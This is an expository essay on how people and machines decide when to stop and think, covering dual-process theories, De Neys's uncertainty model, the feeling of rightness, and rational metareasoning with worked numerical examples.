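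Using more information and more calculation doesn't guarantee a better answer either, and can lower accuracy. A person can predict something by counting the clues in its favour, a method called tallying. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, instead uses past data to calculate how much weight to give each clue. Averaged over 20 studies, tallying made more accurate predictions. Weights calculated from limited data partly reflect chance patterns in that data, which don't recur in new cases. Tallying isn't always more accurate, and this is a comparison of two formulas rather than two ways of thinking.

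People who do well on tests of reflection may also have good intuitions. *Intuition in decision making* reports that high scorers on Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test made better risky choices and relied more on intuition. The researchers estimated that reliance using a mathematical model of how the choices unfolded, but the finding fits badly with the idea that reflective people succeed by distrusting their first response.

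### When to trust a quick answer

Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition*, treats the choice between intuition and analysis as dependent on conditions, and notes that most decisions involve both. Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on those conditions in a 2009 paper subtitled "A Failure to Disagree". They came from opposite sides, since Kahneman had spent much of his career on the errors that intuition produces, while Klein is a psychologist known for studying the intuitions of experienced professionals such as firefighters.

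Kahneman and Klein agreed that an intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough for the available clues to predict what will happen, and the person has to have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those regularities. The person's confidence is not a good substitute for either condition.

These conditions explain why a chess master's quick move is more trustworthy than the investment officer's decision to buy Ford stock. Chess has fixed rules, similar positions recur, and opponents often exploit a bad move within a few turns. Share prices depend on many things that a car show doesn't reveal, and when a price moves months later, it is hard to learn which clue should have predicted it. The officer could have had decades of experience without developing a reliable intuition.

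Evans and Stanovich call an environment benign if it contains useful clues that a person has practised using and nobody is exploiting those who rely on them. An environment is hostile if it lacks such clues or if others arrange them for their own advantage, as advertisers and people who design supermarket layouts do. The bat-and-ball problem is hostile because its numbers make a wrong answer look natural. Experiments that use such problems can show how intuition fails, but not how often it fails in ordinary life.

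### The decision remains under either view

Melnikoff and Bargh (2023), in *Hoist by its own petard*, argue that dual-process theorists created some of their own puzzles. Theorists who claim there are two systems have to explain how those systems work, and Melnikoff and Bargh think nobody has done so because the systems do not exist.

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, who believe in one kind of process, still face the switch problem, because they have to explain how a person chooses a rule. They suggest that the task and the person's memory first limit which rules are available. The person then chooses among those according to how much attention and motivation they have, how hard each rule is to apply, and how well it seems to suit the situation. Choosing between an easy rule and a laborious one raises the same difficulty as choosing between intuition and deliberation, because the person has to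 judge in advance whether the extra work will be worthwhile.

Forst and Glöckner's participants had to trade speed against accuracy even if they used a single process throughout. The deliberate group took about two thirds longer and got four more choices right in every hundred. Whether the extra accuracy is worth the time depends on the value of a right answer and of a few seconds, not on how many systems there are.

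Choosing a strategy may take mental capacity. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer cite research on tasks where a simple rule, deciding by the single best clue, worked best. People who used that rule had higher IQs than people who used more complicated ones. The researchers who found this suggested that the mental demand came from selecting the strategy rather than carrying it out.

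## How do people know when to stop and think?

People sometimes stop to think because no answer comes to mind or because something surprises them. De Neys gives the example of someone who expects a new colleague called Sue to be a woman and then hears that Sue is a man.

It is hard to explain how people know to stop and think when their quick answer is wrong but nothing contradicts it, as with 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem. De Neys argues that traditional dual-process theories can't explain how anyone starts deliberating in this case, because they assume that only deliberation can find the better answer, an assumption called exclusivity. A person who hasn't yet deliberated therefore can't notice that the better answer conflicts with the quick one. Someone who deliberated about everything to check would notice the conflict, but would save no effort by having a fast mode.

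### Where the usual explanations fail

In Kahneman's theory, System 2 monitors System 1 and intervenes when System 1's answer conflicts with its own. But System 2 doesn't work out its own answer until it has intervened, so it has nothing to compare with System 1's answer beforehand. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, it can't detect that 10 cents is wrong by comparing it with 5 cents, because it hasn't yet calculated the 5 cents.

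A popular fix is to assume that System 2 normally monitors at low effort and works harder when it detects a problem. De Neys replies that if low-effort thinking can produce 5 cents, nobody needs hard thinking to solve the puzzle, and people with little mental capacity should do as well as anyone. If it can't, it has nothing to compare 10 cents with.

This reply leaves out that people can sometimes reject an answer without knowing the right one, for example by adding up the prices of the bat and the ball and seeing that the total is too high. A habit of running easy checks like this on every answer would let low-effort monitoring catch some mistakes. But many judgments have no easy check. To check a choice between the two trays of marbles, a person has to compare the proportions, and doing that solves the problem.

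Some theorists add a third system that automatically compares the outputs of the other two and triggers more thought when they differ. This doesn't explain how people know when to stop and think, because the third system has nothing to compare until System 2 has produced an answer.

Sloman's theory needs no switch to turn on slow thinking, because it runs alongside fast thinking from the start. De Neys objects that people would then spend effort on every question, including the many that intuition gets right. They would also have to either wait for the slow process before answering, which would prevent quick responses, or answer without knowing whether the two processes agree.

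The last option is that people deliberate only when no answer comes to mind or someone tells them to. De Neys accepts that this view is coherent, and it explains why so many people say 10 cents. But it can't explain why some people correct themselves without prompting, like those who crossed out 10 cents on Frederick's answer sheets.

### De Neys's uncertainty model

De Neys concludes that a working explanation must meet two conditions. The decision to deliberate must itself be quick and effortless, because otherwise something else would have to start it. Quick thinking must also sometimes produce the better answer, so that the tempting answer has something to conflict with. He says theorists can keep exclusivity only if they accept that people have no reliable way of switching by themselves.

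His own model works as follows:

1. A problem brings one or more answers to mind. Each has a strength between 0 and 1, which can rise and fall from moment to moment. The more a person has practised giving an answer to that kind of problem, the stronger it is.
2. The closer two competing answers are in strength, the more uncertain the person feels. De Neys suggests the formula U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|, where I₁ and I₂ are the two strengths and U is the uncertainty.
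3. If U rises above a threshold, the person starts to deliberate. Otherwise they give the stronger answer.
4. Deliberation changes the strengths, for example by suppressing one answer or finding a reason for another. When U falls below the threshold, the person stops deliberating.

The two trays of marbles show how this works. In the conflict problem, the small tray is the better choice. In the no-conflict problem, the large tray is better in both respects, so only one answer comes to mind. The people, strengths and threshold (0.7) below are invented.

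| Person and problem | Strength of "large tray" | Strength of "small tray" | Uncertainty U | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, conflict | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Deliberates |
| Ben, conflict | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Picks the large tray |
| Cara, conflict | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Picks the small tray |
| Ana or Ben, no conflict | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | Picks the large tray |

Ana is the only one who deliberates. Suppose she works out that 1 in 10 is the same as 10 in 100. The strength of "small tray" might rise to 0.9 and that of "large tray" fall to 0.5, lowering U to 0.6, so she stops and picks the small tray. She could also stop at the wrong answer. If she thought of a bad reason for preferring the large tray, the strength of "large tray" might rise to 0.95 while "small tray" stayed at 0.6. U would then be 0.65, and she would stop and pick the large tray. If she looked for such a reason and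 found none, "large tray" might drop to 0.7. U would rise to 0.9, and she would keep thinking.

Cara represents the people in the two-response experiments who give the right answer immediately. She can do this because she has practised comparing proportions until the answer comes automatically. Ben represents those who choose wrongly but show some sign of doubt. His uncertainty is higher for the conflict problem (0.5) than for the no-conflict one (0.2), but not high enough to make him deliberate.

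De Neys describes the model as a first sketch. Its formula gives two very weak answers (0.1 each) the same uncertainty as two very strong ones (0.9 each), although a clash between strong answers seems more worth thinking about. He suggests multiplying by both strengths, so that U = (1 − |I₁ − I₂|) × I₁ × I₂. The weak pair then scores 0.01 and the strong pair 0.81. But U also becomes zero whenever only one answer comes to mind, or none. A person with no idea of the answer would then feel no need to think, contrary to the original formula and to what usually happens.

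### The feeling of rightness

Under this model, people need a quick internal signal of how far to trust an answer. In *Intuition, reason, and metacognition* (2011), Valerie Thompson and her colleagues studied such a signal by asking participants in two-response experiments to rate how right their quick answer felt, which Thompson calls the feeling of rightness. The weaker the feeling, the longer people spent rethinking and the more often they changed their answer.

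The feeling that an answer is right seems to depend partly on how easily the answer came. Thompson and six colleagues tested this in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013) with "if… then" arguments and base-rate problems, in which a description of a person suggests a different answer from the make-up of the group. For example, people might be told that someone drawn at random from 995 men and 5 women likes shopping, then asked whether that person is a man or a woman. The faster people produced their first answer, the more right it felt, and the more right it felt, the less they thought about it afterwards.

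The same pattern appears in Wason's card problem, where most people want to turn over the cards that the rule mentions. When 104 people judged the cards one at a time, they chose the cards named in the rule faster than they made other choices. Those choices also felt more right, and people spent less time reconsidering them. This helps explain why people rarely correct this mistake.

The feeling of rightness influences how long people think, but it isn't a dependable guide to who is right. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) review research on meta-reasoning, the processes by which people monitor and control their own thinking. They conclude that confidence plays an important part in regulating effort, even though it doesn't always match accuracy.

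These studies also leave open what produces the feeling. De Neys points out that if people deliberate when an answer comes with difficulty, we still need to explain what makes it difficult. He proposes that a second answer competes with the first. As evidence, he can cite the finding that people who pick the wrong tray are usually slower and less confident about that choice. Researchers have found similar results with moral dilemmas, using a control question that asks whether it is acceptable to kill five people to save one.

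### Do hard-to-read fonts make people think?

If difficulty prompts deliberation, making a problem harder to read might make people reason better. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Overcoming Intuition* by giving Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test to 40 Princeton students, half in a clear font and half in a faint, small one. Ninety percent of the students with the clear font got at least one of the three problems wrong, compared with 35 percent of those with the faint one.

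The result became famous, partly because Kahneman described it in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, but it did not hold up. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined data from the original experiment and 16 attempts to repeat it. The font made no difference to how many problems people solved. Meyer and colleagues also found no effect among people of higher or lower ability, or in different experimental settings. People took slightly longer over the hard-to-read problems, but there was little sign that they used the extra time to reason.

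The failure doesn't contradict the work on the feeling of rightness, because trouble reading a question is different from trouble finding an answer. A person who has to squint at the bat-and-ball problem still thinks of 10 cents immediately. But the failure does remove the best-known evidence that experimenters can improve people's reasoning just by making a task feel difficult. Most of the remaining evidence links people's feelings to how long they think, and both might depend on something else, such as their familiarity with that kind of problem.

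The psychologist Daphna Oyserman relies on a similar experiment in her commentary on De Neys's article. Participants rated wedding photographs and then took the Cognitive Reflection Test. Some saw a white dress, a black suit and a white tiered cake, while others saw purple and green clothes and a cake decorated with cogs. Those who saw the unusual wedding scored higher. Oyserman concludes that people can be prompted to deliberate by sensing that something is wrong in their surroundings, even when it is unrelated to the problem. De Neys agrees that his model needs to include outside signals. Since the font effect vanished in larger samples, this result needs to be repeated with similarly large samples before anyone builds on it.

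### Is the quick answer really logical?

A more basic doubt concerns the second answer, on which De Neys's whole model depends. His critics Simon Handley, Omid Ghasemi and Michal Bialek had themselves found that people seem to sense, without deliberating, whether an argument is logically valid. For example, when people judge only whether a conclusion is believable, whether it follows logically still affects their judgment.

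Their later experiments suggest that people were responding to matching wording rather than to logic. The wording of the conclusion tended to match that of the premises in the valid arguments but not in the invalid ones. When the researchers wrote invalid arguments with matching wording, people's supposed sense of logic was just as strong. Training in logic helped people judge validity when asked to, but it did not reduce the effect of matching when they judged believability.

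If this is right, the quick signal is reliable only when surface features match logic. When they don't, a person may feel doubt about a good answer or none about a bad one. In his reply, De Neys considers it unlikely that people happened to pick up cues unrelated to the better answer in so many kinds of problem. He thinks practice makes people's intuitions overlap at least partly with careful reasoning, but accepts that this needs testing. He also stresses that his model explains how people can switch at the right time and doesn't claim that they always do.

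### When thinking isn't worth the effort

A person can be very uncertain and still have good reason not to think. Gordon Pennycook, a psychologist who has proposed his own model of how conflict triggers deliberation, gives the example of someone who feels highly uncertain about a problem but doesn't bother to try because it is far too complicated. But in De Neys's model, uncertainty above the threshold always starts deliberation, which continues until uncertainty falls below the threshold. Rakefet Ackerman and Kinga Morsanyi object that, taken literally, this would leave people thinking forever about a question they can't answer.

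In Ackerman's diminishing criterion model, people set a level of confidence they want to reach and lower it as time passes. Someone might hold out for near certainty at first and accept a reasonable guess two minutes later. People also set a time limit, after which they may say "I don't know" rather than give an answer they don't trust. De Neys has suggested that people might care less about a problem the longer it takes, and he says Ackerman's model could be a good way to make that idea precise.

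A theory from neuroscience deals with costs more directly. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The Expected Value of Control*, propose that the brain weighs up how much mental effort to invest, and in what. For each option it estimates the value of the likely outcomes and subtracts the cost of the effort:

expected value of control = Σ (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome) − cost of the effort

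"The Expected Value of Control" (Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen, 2013) proposes that the brain estimates the expected reward from each level of mental effort, subtracts a penalty for the effort, and chooses the level with the highest result. It also proposes that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, does this calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a right answer is worth 10 points. A person would get it 50 percent of the time by guessing, 80 percent of the time with moderate effort, which has a penalty of 1 point, and 85 percent of the time with intense effort, which has a penalty of 3. The three options are worth 5, 7 and 5.5 points, so moderate effort is best. If a right answer were worth only 1 point, they would be worth 0.5, −0.2 and −2.15, and the person should guess.

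This explains Pennycook's example. If an hour of thought raises the chance of solving a problem from 2 to 3 percent, giving up can be the best choice even for someone who is as uncertain as possible. Miroslav Sirota, another commentator, cites early evidence that people reason this way. Offering a reward or imposing a cost changed how long people spent correcting their first answers, which changed how many problems they got right.

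The theory is hard to apply to reasoning for two reasons. First, researchers have mostly tested it on simpler tasks, such as naming the colour of the ink in which a different colour word is printed. Second, people usually know that those tasks take effort, whereas De Neys points out that dual-process theorists want to explain cases where a person already has a plausible answer and doesn't realise that more thought would help.

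The other difficulty is where the estimates come from. To know that effort would raise the chance of a right answer from 50 to 80 percent, a person needs some idea of what the effort would achieve before making it. De Neys adds that the calculation has to be easy, or the person would first have to decide whether to do it. He was answering Pennycook, who had asked whether people weigh the effort against the benefit before they start deliberating or only when deciding how long to continue. If they do it beforehand, De Neys says, quick thinking has to be able to handle the calculation.

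### Choosing between habit and planning

A similar choice arises when an animal can act either from habit or by planning. When rats have learned to press a lever for food and an experimenter then makes that food unappealing, those with moderate training press less, but many with very long training keep pressing. This suggests that the moderately trained rats consider what pressing will bring, while those that keep pressing have formed a habit.

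Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, built a mathematical model of how animals choose actions. One part plans by looking ahead through the likely consequences of each action. The other stores a single value for each action, built up from past rewards. Each part also estimates how uncertain its own values are, and the part with less uncertainty controls what the animal does.

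Planning makes better use of limited experience than habit does, so its estimates are more certain early in training. With long training, habit's stored values become more accurate. Planning also improves, but looking many steps ahead introduces errors that more experience doesn't remove, so habit eventually takes over.

Both this model and De Neys's use uncertainty, but in De Neys's a person compares the strengths of two answers, whereas the rat model compares how reliable two methods are. Comparing methods has the advantage that the animal can mistrust its habit without having a rival answer in mind. But in the rat model, both methods work out their values before they are compared, so the model explains which method wins but not how an animal would avoid the work of planning. De Neys makes the same objection to theories in which deliberation is always running.

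### Learning when to think

People may learn from experience which situations are worth the effort of thinking longer. Melnikoff and Bargh, the critics who think the two systems don't exist, favour a model of this kind by Falk Lieder and colleagues. Someone who has often done better by ignoring a first hunch on a certain kind of problem comes to value effort more when a similar problem appears. They don't need the right answer, or even a second answer, to know that first hunches tend to be wrong on such problems. Drawing on research into how people control their attention, Braem, Held and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Learning how to reason and deciding when to decide* that people learn to detect intuitively when they need to think further.

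Braem and colleagues also doubt that deliberating means starting up a separate system. In many models of decision-making, a person gathers evidence for each option until one of them has enough. A person who feels uncertain could simply demand more evidence before answering, so uncertainty would change the settings of a single process. De Neys replies that his model doesn't depend on two different kinds of process, and he welcomes the idea that learning could make the decision to deliberate take little effort.

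Learning also weakens his claim that people can't reliably switch to deliberation when only deliberation can find the better answer. He is right that people can't notice a conflict with an answer they don't have, but they can learn to recognise the kinds of question that often go wrong. A student who has been caught out by the bat-and-ball problem may slow down at the next puzzle about prices, even with no idea what the answer is.

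People can act on this kind of knowledge before any answer comes to mind. In another commentary on De Neys's article, the persuasion researchers Richard Petty, Duane Wegener and Pablo Briñol argue that people who see a judgment as important may think carefully from the start, instead of correcting a quick answer. De Neys doesn't dispute that reasoning can start this way.

But a learned sense of when to think is itself an intuition, and Kahneman and Klein argue that an intuition can be trusted only if it was learned in regular situations, through practice with feedback. A student who gets marked homework back every week can learn which sums need checking. Most people who answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball puzzle never find out that they were wrong, so they have no reason to be more careful next time.

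## When is more computation worth its cost?

A student who slows down at puzzles about prices has learned that extra thought is worthwhile on them. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have tried to work out exactly when extra thought is worthwhile, for both people and machines. Their theory is called rational metareasoning, where metareasoning means reasoning about how much, and in what way, to reason.

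### Counting the cost of thought

The classical theory of rational choice ignores the time and computation it takes to choose. An ideally rational person or machine takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that finding this action takes time, so no such person or machine can exist except in trivial situations. A chess program designed this way would eventually pick the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

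Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, objected to this ideal in 1955. He wanted a theory of rational behaviour that fits "the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). He proposed satisficing, which means setting a standard in advance and taking the first option that meets it. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes a traveller who wants a hotel room under $150, within five miles of a conference, with three stars and breakfast. The traveller books the first room that qualifies and saves a lot of searching, but may miss an excellent $100 room six miles away.

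Satisficing doesn't settle how high the standard should be. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a general criterion, which he called type II rationality: maximise expected utility after taking the cost of deliberation into account. The cost is essential. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes a principle sometimes named after Good, that free information can only help a decision maker, who at worst ends up no better off than before. If thinking were free, an ideal reasoner would never have a reason to stop. (The principle assumes that the reasoner uses information correctly, which the handball players who judged worse with more time did not.)

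Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned Good's criterion into a procedure for machines, most fully in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. They treated each computation as an action with its own benefit and cost.

### The value of a computation

The value of a computation is the improvement a thinker can expect from doing it, less what it costs:

value of computation = expected utility of acting after the computation − expected utility of acting now − cost of the computation

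In *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, Liu (1999) summarises the ideal procedure, in which the thinker keeps doing whichever computation has the highest value until every value is negative, and then acts. Liu lists two kinds of computation that are not worth doing: those that take more time than their benefit justifies, and those that can't change what the thinker does.

An example in Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003) shows how a computation can fail to make a difference. A robot can dig at one of three sites. The first has a 1 in 8 chance of gold, worth 5. The second has a 1 in 2 chance of silver, worth 3, and the third has a 1 in 2 chance of copper, worth 2. Staying put is worth 1. If the robot has to act immediately, it should dig for silver, which is worth 1.5 on average.

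Suppose the robot can first run a test that always shows whether the silver is there. Half the time it will find silver and get 3, and otherwise it will get 1, so acting after the test is worth 2 on average, which is 0.5 more than acting without it. The test is therefore worth doing if running it reduces the payoff by less than 0.5.

Suppose the test has found silver. The robot is still completely unsure about the copper, but testing for it is now worthless, because even if the copper is there, it is worth less than the silver. A test for gold still has some value, because finding gold would change where the robot digs. Conitzer and Sandholm note that the same calculation applies when the tests are steps of computation.

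In De Neys's model, enough uncertainty between two answers starts deliberation, but here uncertainty is a reason to think only if thinking could reduce it and the result could change what the thinker does.

### Easy, hard and hopeless tasks

Suppose a person or program can either answer each task quickly or think first. The numbers in this example are invented. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 10, and thinking carries a penalty of 1. Easy tasks make up 80 percent of the mix and hard tasks the other 20 percent. The last row describes a third kind of task, which is not yet part of the mix.

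| Task | Right if fast | Right if slow | Expected loss if fast | Expected loss if slow | Value of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 99% | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| Hard | 30% | 80% | 7.0 | 3.0 | +4.0 |
| Hopeless | 5% | 6% | 9.5 | 10.4 | −0.9 |

A quick answer to an easy task is wrong 2 percent of the time, and an error carries a loss of 10, so the expected loss is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. Thinking halves the risk of error but adds a loss of 1, which brings the expected loss to 0.01 × 10 + 1 = 1.1.

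Suppose 80% of tasks are easy and 20% are hard. Without thinking, a system loses 0.2 on an easy task and 7 on a hard one. With thinking, it loses 1.1 and 3, including the loss from the extra computation. A system that never thinks then loses 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 7 = 1.56 per task on average, and one that always thinks loses only slightly less, 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.48. One that thinks only on the hard tasks loses 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.76. Sorting the tasks therefore saves at most 1.48 − 0.76 = 0.72 per task compared with always thinking. If the sorting itself adds more than that to the loss, the system should think about every task.

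Thinking about the hopeless task, the most difficult of the three, is as wasteful as thinking about the easy one. In both cases, thinking costs 1 and raises the chance of a right answer by one percentage point, which saves only 0.1. So a system should predict how much it will gain from thinking, rather than how difficult the task is. A system that recognised difficulty perfectly and thought about every difficult task would lose 0.9 on each hopeless one. If hopeless tasks outnumbered hard ones by more than about four to one, it would do better never to think.

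Thinking is worthwhile when the gain in the probability of a right answer, multiplied by the loss from an error, exceeds the loss from the computation used. Whether to think therefore depends on the loss from an error, even if the tasks stay the same. The next table gives the average loss per task for the earlier mix of easy and hard tasks.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Never think | Always think | Think only on hard tasks | Most that perfect sorting can save |
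|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 1.05 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 1.24 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 7.80 | 3.40 | 3.00 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 31.20 | 10.60 | 11.40 | 0 |

If the penalty for an error is below 2, thinking isn't worthwhile even on hard tasks, and if it is above 100, thinking is worthwhile even on easy ones. In either case, the system doesn't need to tell easy tasks from hard ones. Doing so is most useful between these extremes, when always thinking and never thinking are about equally good.

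In practice, a system will sometimes mistake hard tasks for easy ones and easy tasks for hard ones. Answering a hard task quickly adds 4 to the loss, whereas thinking about an easy one adds 0.9. The system should think whenever the chance that a task is hard exceeds 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 4), or about 18 percent. Even a rather unreliable sorter helps. One that catches 80 percent of the hard tasks and wrongly labels 10 percent of the easy ones as hard reduces the average loss to 0.99.

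Thorstad describes the bat-and-ball problem as a trade-off between avoiding errors and checking less. To catch every bad hunch, people would have to check all their hunches, including the great majority that are right. Checking less means getting some answers wrong, so answering 10 cents does not show that a person has a bad way of deciding when to think. Thorstad also cites Frederick's finding that people rarely make mistakes on similar problems that lack the tempting numbers, and takes it as a sign that they seldom trust unreliable hunches.

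This is a fair defence of the people who answer 10 cents, but it doesn't show that they check as often as they should. That depends on how much a wrong answer matters to them and how much they mind the effort of checking, and there is no obvious way to measure either for a puzzle on a questionnaire.

### Deciding whether to decide

The tables depend on already knowing how much thinking would help on each kind of task. Working that out takes thought too, so the thinker seems to have to decide whether to do that as well.

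Thorstad illustrates the problem with the example of a person deciding how much to save for retirement. At first the options are amounts of money. But the person also has to choose how to decide, perhaps by spending an evening with a spreadsheet or by copying a colleague, so the options also include ways of deciding. There are several ways to choose between the spreadsheet and the colleague, and several ways to choose among those. The reason for adding the first new level applies equally to the next, so there is no obvious place to stop.

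Some theorists try to answer this regress mathematically, by proving that the sequence of ever larger problems approaches a limit, or that beyond some level a rational thinker always ends up with the same action. Thorstad doubts that real people face problems like these, because each extra level is much harder to solve than the last and soon adds little, and people rarely hold such elaborate descriptions of their choices in mind.

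In practice, a system needs to decide how much effort to spend on choosing a method before using it. Horvitz, in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studied how to divide time between this planning, called metareasoning, and solving the problem itself. Metareasoning can make the problem easier, but it takes time away from solving it. For example, suppose a job takes 16 hours with no planning, and 16 ÷ (1 + t) hours after t hours of planning. With three hours of planning, the job takes another four, for a total of seven. With either one or seven hours of planning, the total is nine. Ideally, the system plans until another hour of planning would save less than an hour of work. However, a planner seldom has a formula for how much planning will help.

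### Why the exact answer is out of reach

Computer scientists have studied how hard the metareasoning problem is when every cost and probability is known. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) uses the example of a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At each moment the rover can either carry out its current plan or stay idle and improve it, but while it thinks, its battery drains and the storm gets closer. A perfect decision would compare the long-term results of acting now and thinking longer.

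Lin proved that finding the best policy for such a system is at most polynomially harder than solving the original planning problem. The work grows by no more than some fixed power, so a problem that takes a thousand steps might become one that takes a million. Deciding how long to think can therefore take far longer than thinking. Lin's method for setting up the decision also runs the planner until it finishes, to see what it would have found, so the decision comes too late to save any computation.

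Conitzer and Sandholm found a similar difficulty in a simpler case. A newspaper company has trucks in three cities and from midnight until 5 a.m. to improve their routes. A program improves each city's routes as it runs, and the company knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, the best plan is to spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5. If it had six hours, the best plan would be to drop both of those cities and spend all six on the third, which saves 4.

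Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. It is hard because computing can save nothing for the first few hours and a lot afterwards. Choosing which cities to work on is then like packing a limited bag with items of different weights and values, a standard hard problem. If every hour saved less than the one before, the problem would be easy, because the company could give each hour to the city where it saved most. Returns tend to diminish eventually, but Conitzer and Sandholm point out that many programs have a set-up phase that brings no improvement.

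Other versions are at least as hard. Choosing which site the digging robot should test first is NP-hard, even if each site needs at most one test. Choosing the best sequence of questions to find out what situation a robot is in is PSPACE-hard, so it is probably harder still. These results assume that the thinker knows how its environment works. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) drops that assumption for the simple task of choosing repeatedly between options with unknown probabilities of reward, and has to use approximate solutions even there.

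These results concern the worst case, and many ordinary cases are easier. Conitzer and Sandholm say they do not intend them as an argument against metareasoning. But unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, no general method can always find the best amount of thinking quickly. The limit is stricter for programs in general, because no method can always tell whether a program will finish.

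### Four ways out

Practical systems avoid the regress by settling for a rough decision that costs very little.

A system can decide whether to keep thinking by estimating the value of one more step of thought, assuming it would have to act straight afterwards. If the value is positive, it takes the step and estimates again. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used this method to choose which positions an Othello program should examine. Their program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs judged positions in the same way, so the advantage came from choosing better positions to examine. Lin's approximate planning methods use the same assumption and also did well in experiments.

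Russell and Wefald nevertheless showed that the assumption does not hold in general, because some steps are useful only in combination. Someone who works out that 17 × 4 = 68 is not much closer to knowing 17 × 24. Conitzer and Sandholm give an example in which a robot reaches a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping a hole is worth 1, and a wrong guess destroys the robot. If the robot has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because only that test can identify the gap by itself. If it has time for two, it should first drop an object and listen for it to land. A robot that looked only one step ahead would start with the building check and get 1/3 on average instead of 5/12.

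*Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids this mistake by defining a computation's value to include the benefit of the best computations that could follow it. But calculating that value means looking many steps ahead, which brings back the original difficulty.

**Fixed rules.** A designer can work out a rule once and let the system apply it without further thought, such as "search six moves ahead" or "think if the loss from an error would exceed 50". Russell and Subramanian generalise this idea as bounded optimality, which looks for the program that does best on a given machine over all the situations it will meet, rather than one that finds the best amount of thought for each decision. The regress stops because the program doesn't have to compute whether its rule is a good one. Designing the rule still takes work, but that work is spread over many uses. If finding a rule took 1,000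 units of work and the rule saved 0.5 units per task, it would make up for the design work after 2,000 tasks. However, a rule that suits most tasks can suit a particular one badly, as the traveller's rule for choosing hotels did.

**Learned estimates.** A system can learn how much thinking has helped on similar tasks and look up that estimate when a new task arrives. This spreads the computation in the same way, but lets the amount of thinking vary from task to task. It depends on the system having seen similar tasks and found out how they went.

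A system can stop an anytime algorithm at any point and still get the best answer found so far. Many chess programs, for example, search one move ahead, then two, then three, so they always have a move ready. The system doesn't need to decide in advance how long to think. It can decide after each step whether to continue, and stop when the next step would save less than it costs. Suppose an error costs $10, each step of thought costs $0.50, and the chance of a right answer rises from 30 percent to 50, 65, 72 and 75 percent over four steps. The steps reduce the expected cost of errors by $2, $1.50, $0.70 and $0.30, so the system should stop after the third. This rule works when each step helps less than the one before. If the answer didn't improve until the third step, a system that judged one step at a time would stop too early.

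### How many ways of thinking should there be?

Choosing among methods also takes computation, which affects how many are worth having. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, note that people adjust how much they think even though calculating the best amount exactly is intractable. They suggest that people might choose among a few systems that do different amounts of computation, instead of considering every possible amount. The fast and slow systems of dual-process theory would then be the special case of two systems.

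Milli and colleagues calculated the best number of systems for a person making a single choice between two alternatives, and for a person planning a series of actions whose results depend partly on chance. The best number depended on how much the environment varied and how much effort it took to choose between systems. When two systems were best, one was fast and error-prone and the other was slow and accurate.

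Whether a second method helps depends on the mix of tasks and on how much choosing between methods adds to the loss. If every task were hard, the slow method alone would be enough. With the 80–20 mix of easy and hard tasks, having both methods cuts the average loss from 1.48 to 0.76, before counting the choice itself. If choosing adds 0.2 per task, the total is 0.96, which is still much better than 1.48. If it adds 0.8, the total is 1.56, and the slow method alone would be better. A third method, for tasks that need moderate thought, would have to reduce the loss by more than the more complicated choice added.

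In *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories* (2021), the same researchers asked why people should have two systems "rather than, say, one or 93". They found a plausible range of conditions in which the best design combines a fast system that does not deliberate with a slow one that deliberates and is more accurate on average.

This argument gives dual-process theorists a reason they otherwise lack to expect two systems. It doesn't show that people have two, because the same calculations favour other numbers under other conditions. Critics such as Melnikoff and Bargh could accept the mathematics and still deny that the human mind has two systems. The argument is also about amounts of computation, so it would apply equally well to a single process with two settings.

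*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) takes the two systems as given and derives how often the slow one should step in. In this economic model, System 1 minimises the effort of choosing by favouring options that are familiar or stand out. System 2 overrides System 1's choice when it isn't good enough. The model combines Simon's idea of a minimum standard with Good's idea of taking the effort of thinking into account, but it doesn't solve the switch problem.

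### Learning which strategy to use

People seem to be fairly good at matching their methods to their tasks. They use quicker methods under time pressure, and children learning arithmetic gradually choose more efficient methods. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, review this evidence and ask how people choose. Fully comparing the methods' advantages and disadvantages would usually take much longer than using the most accurate one, so people can't be doing that.

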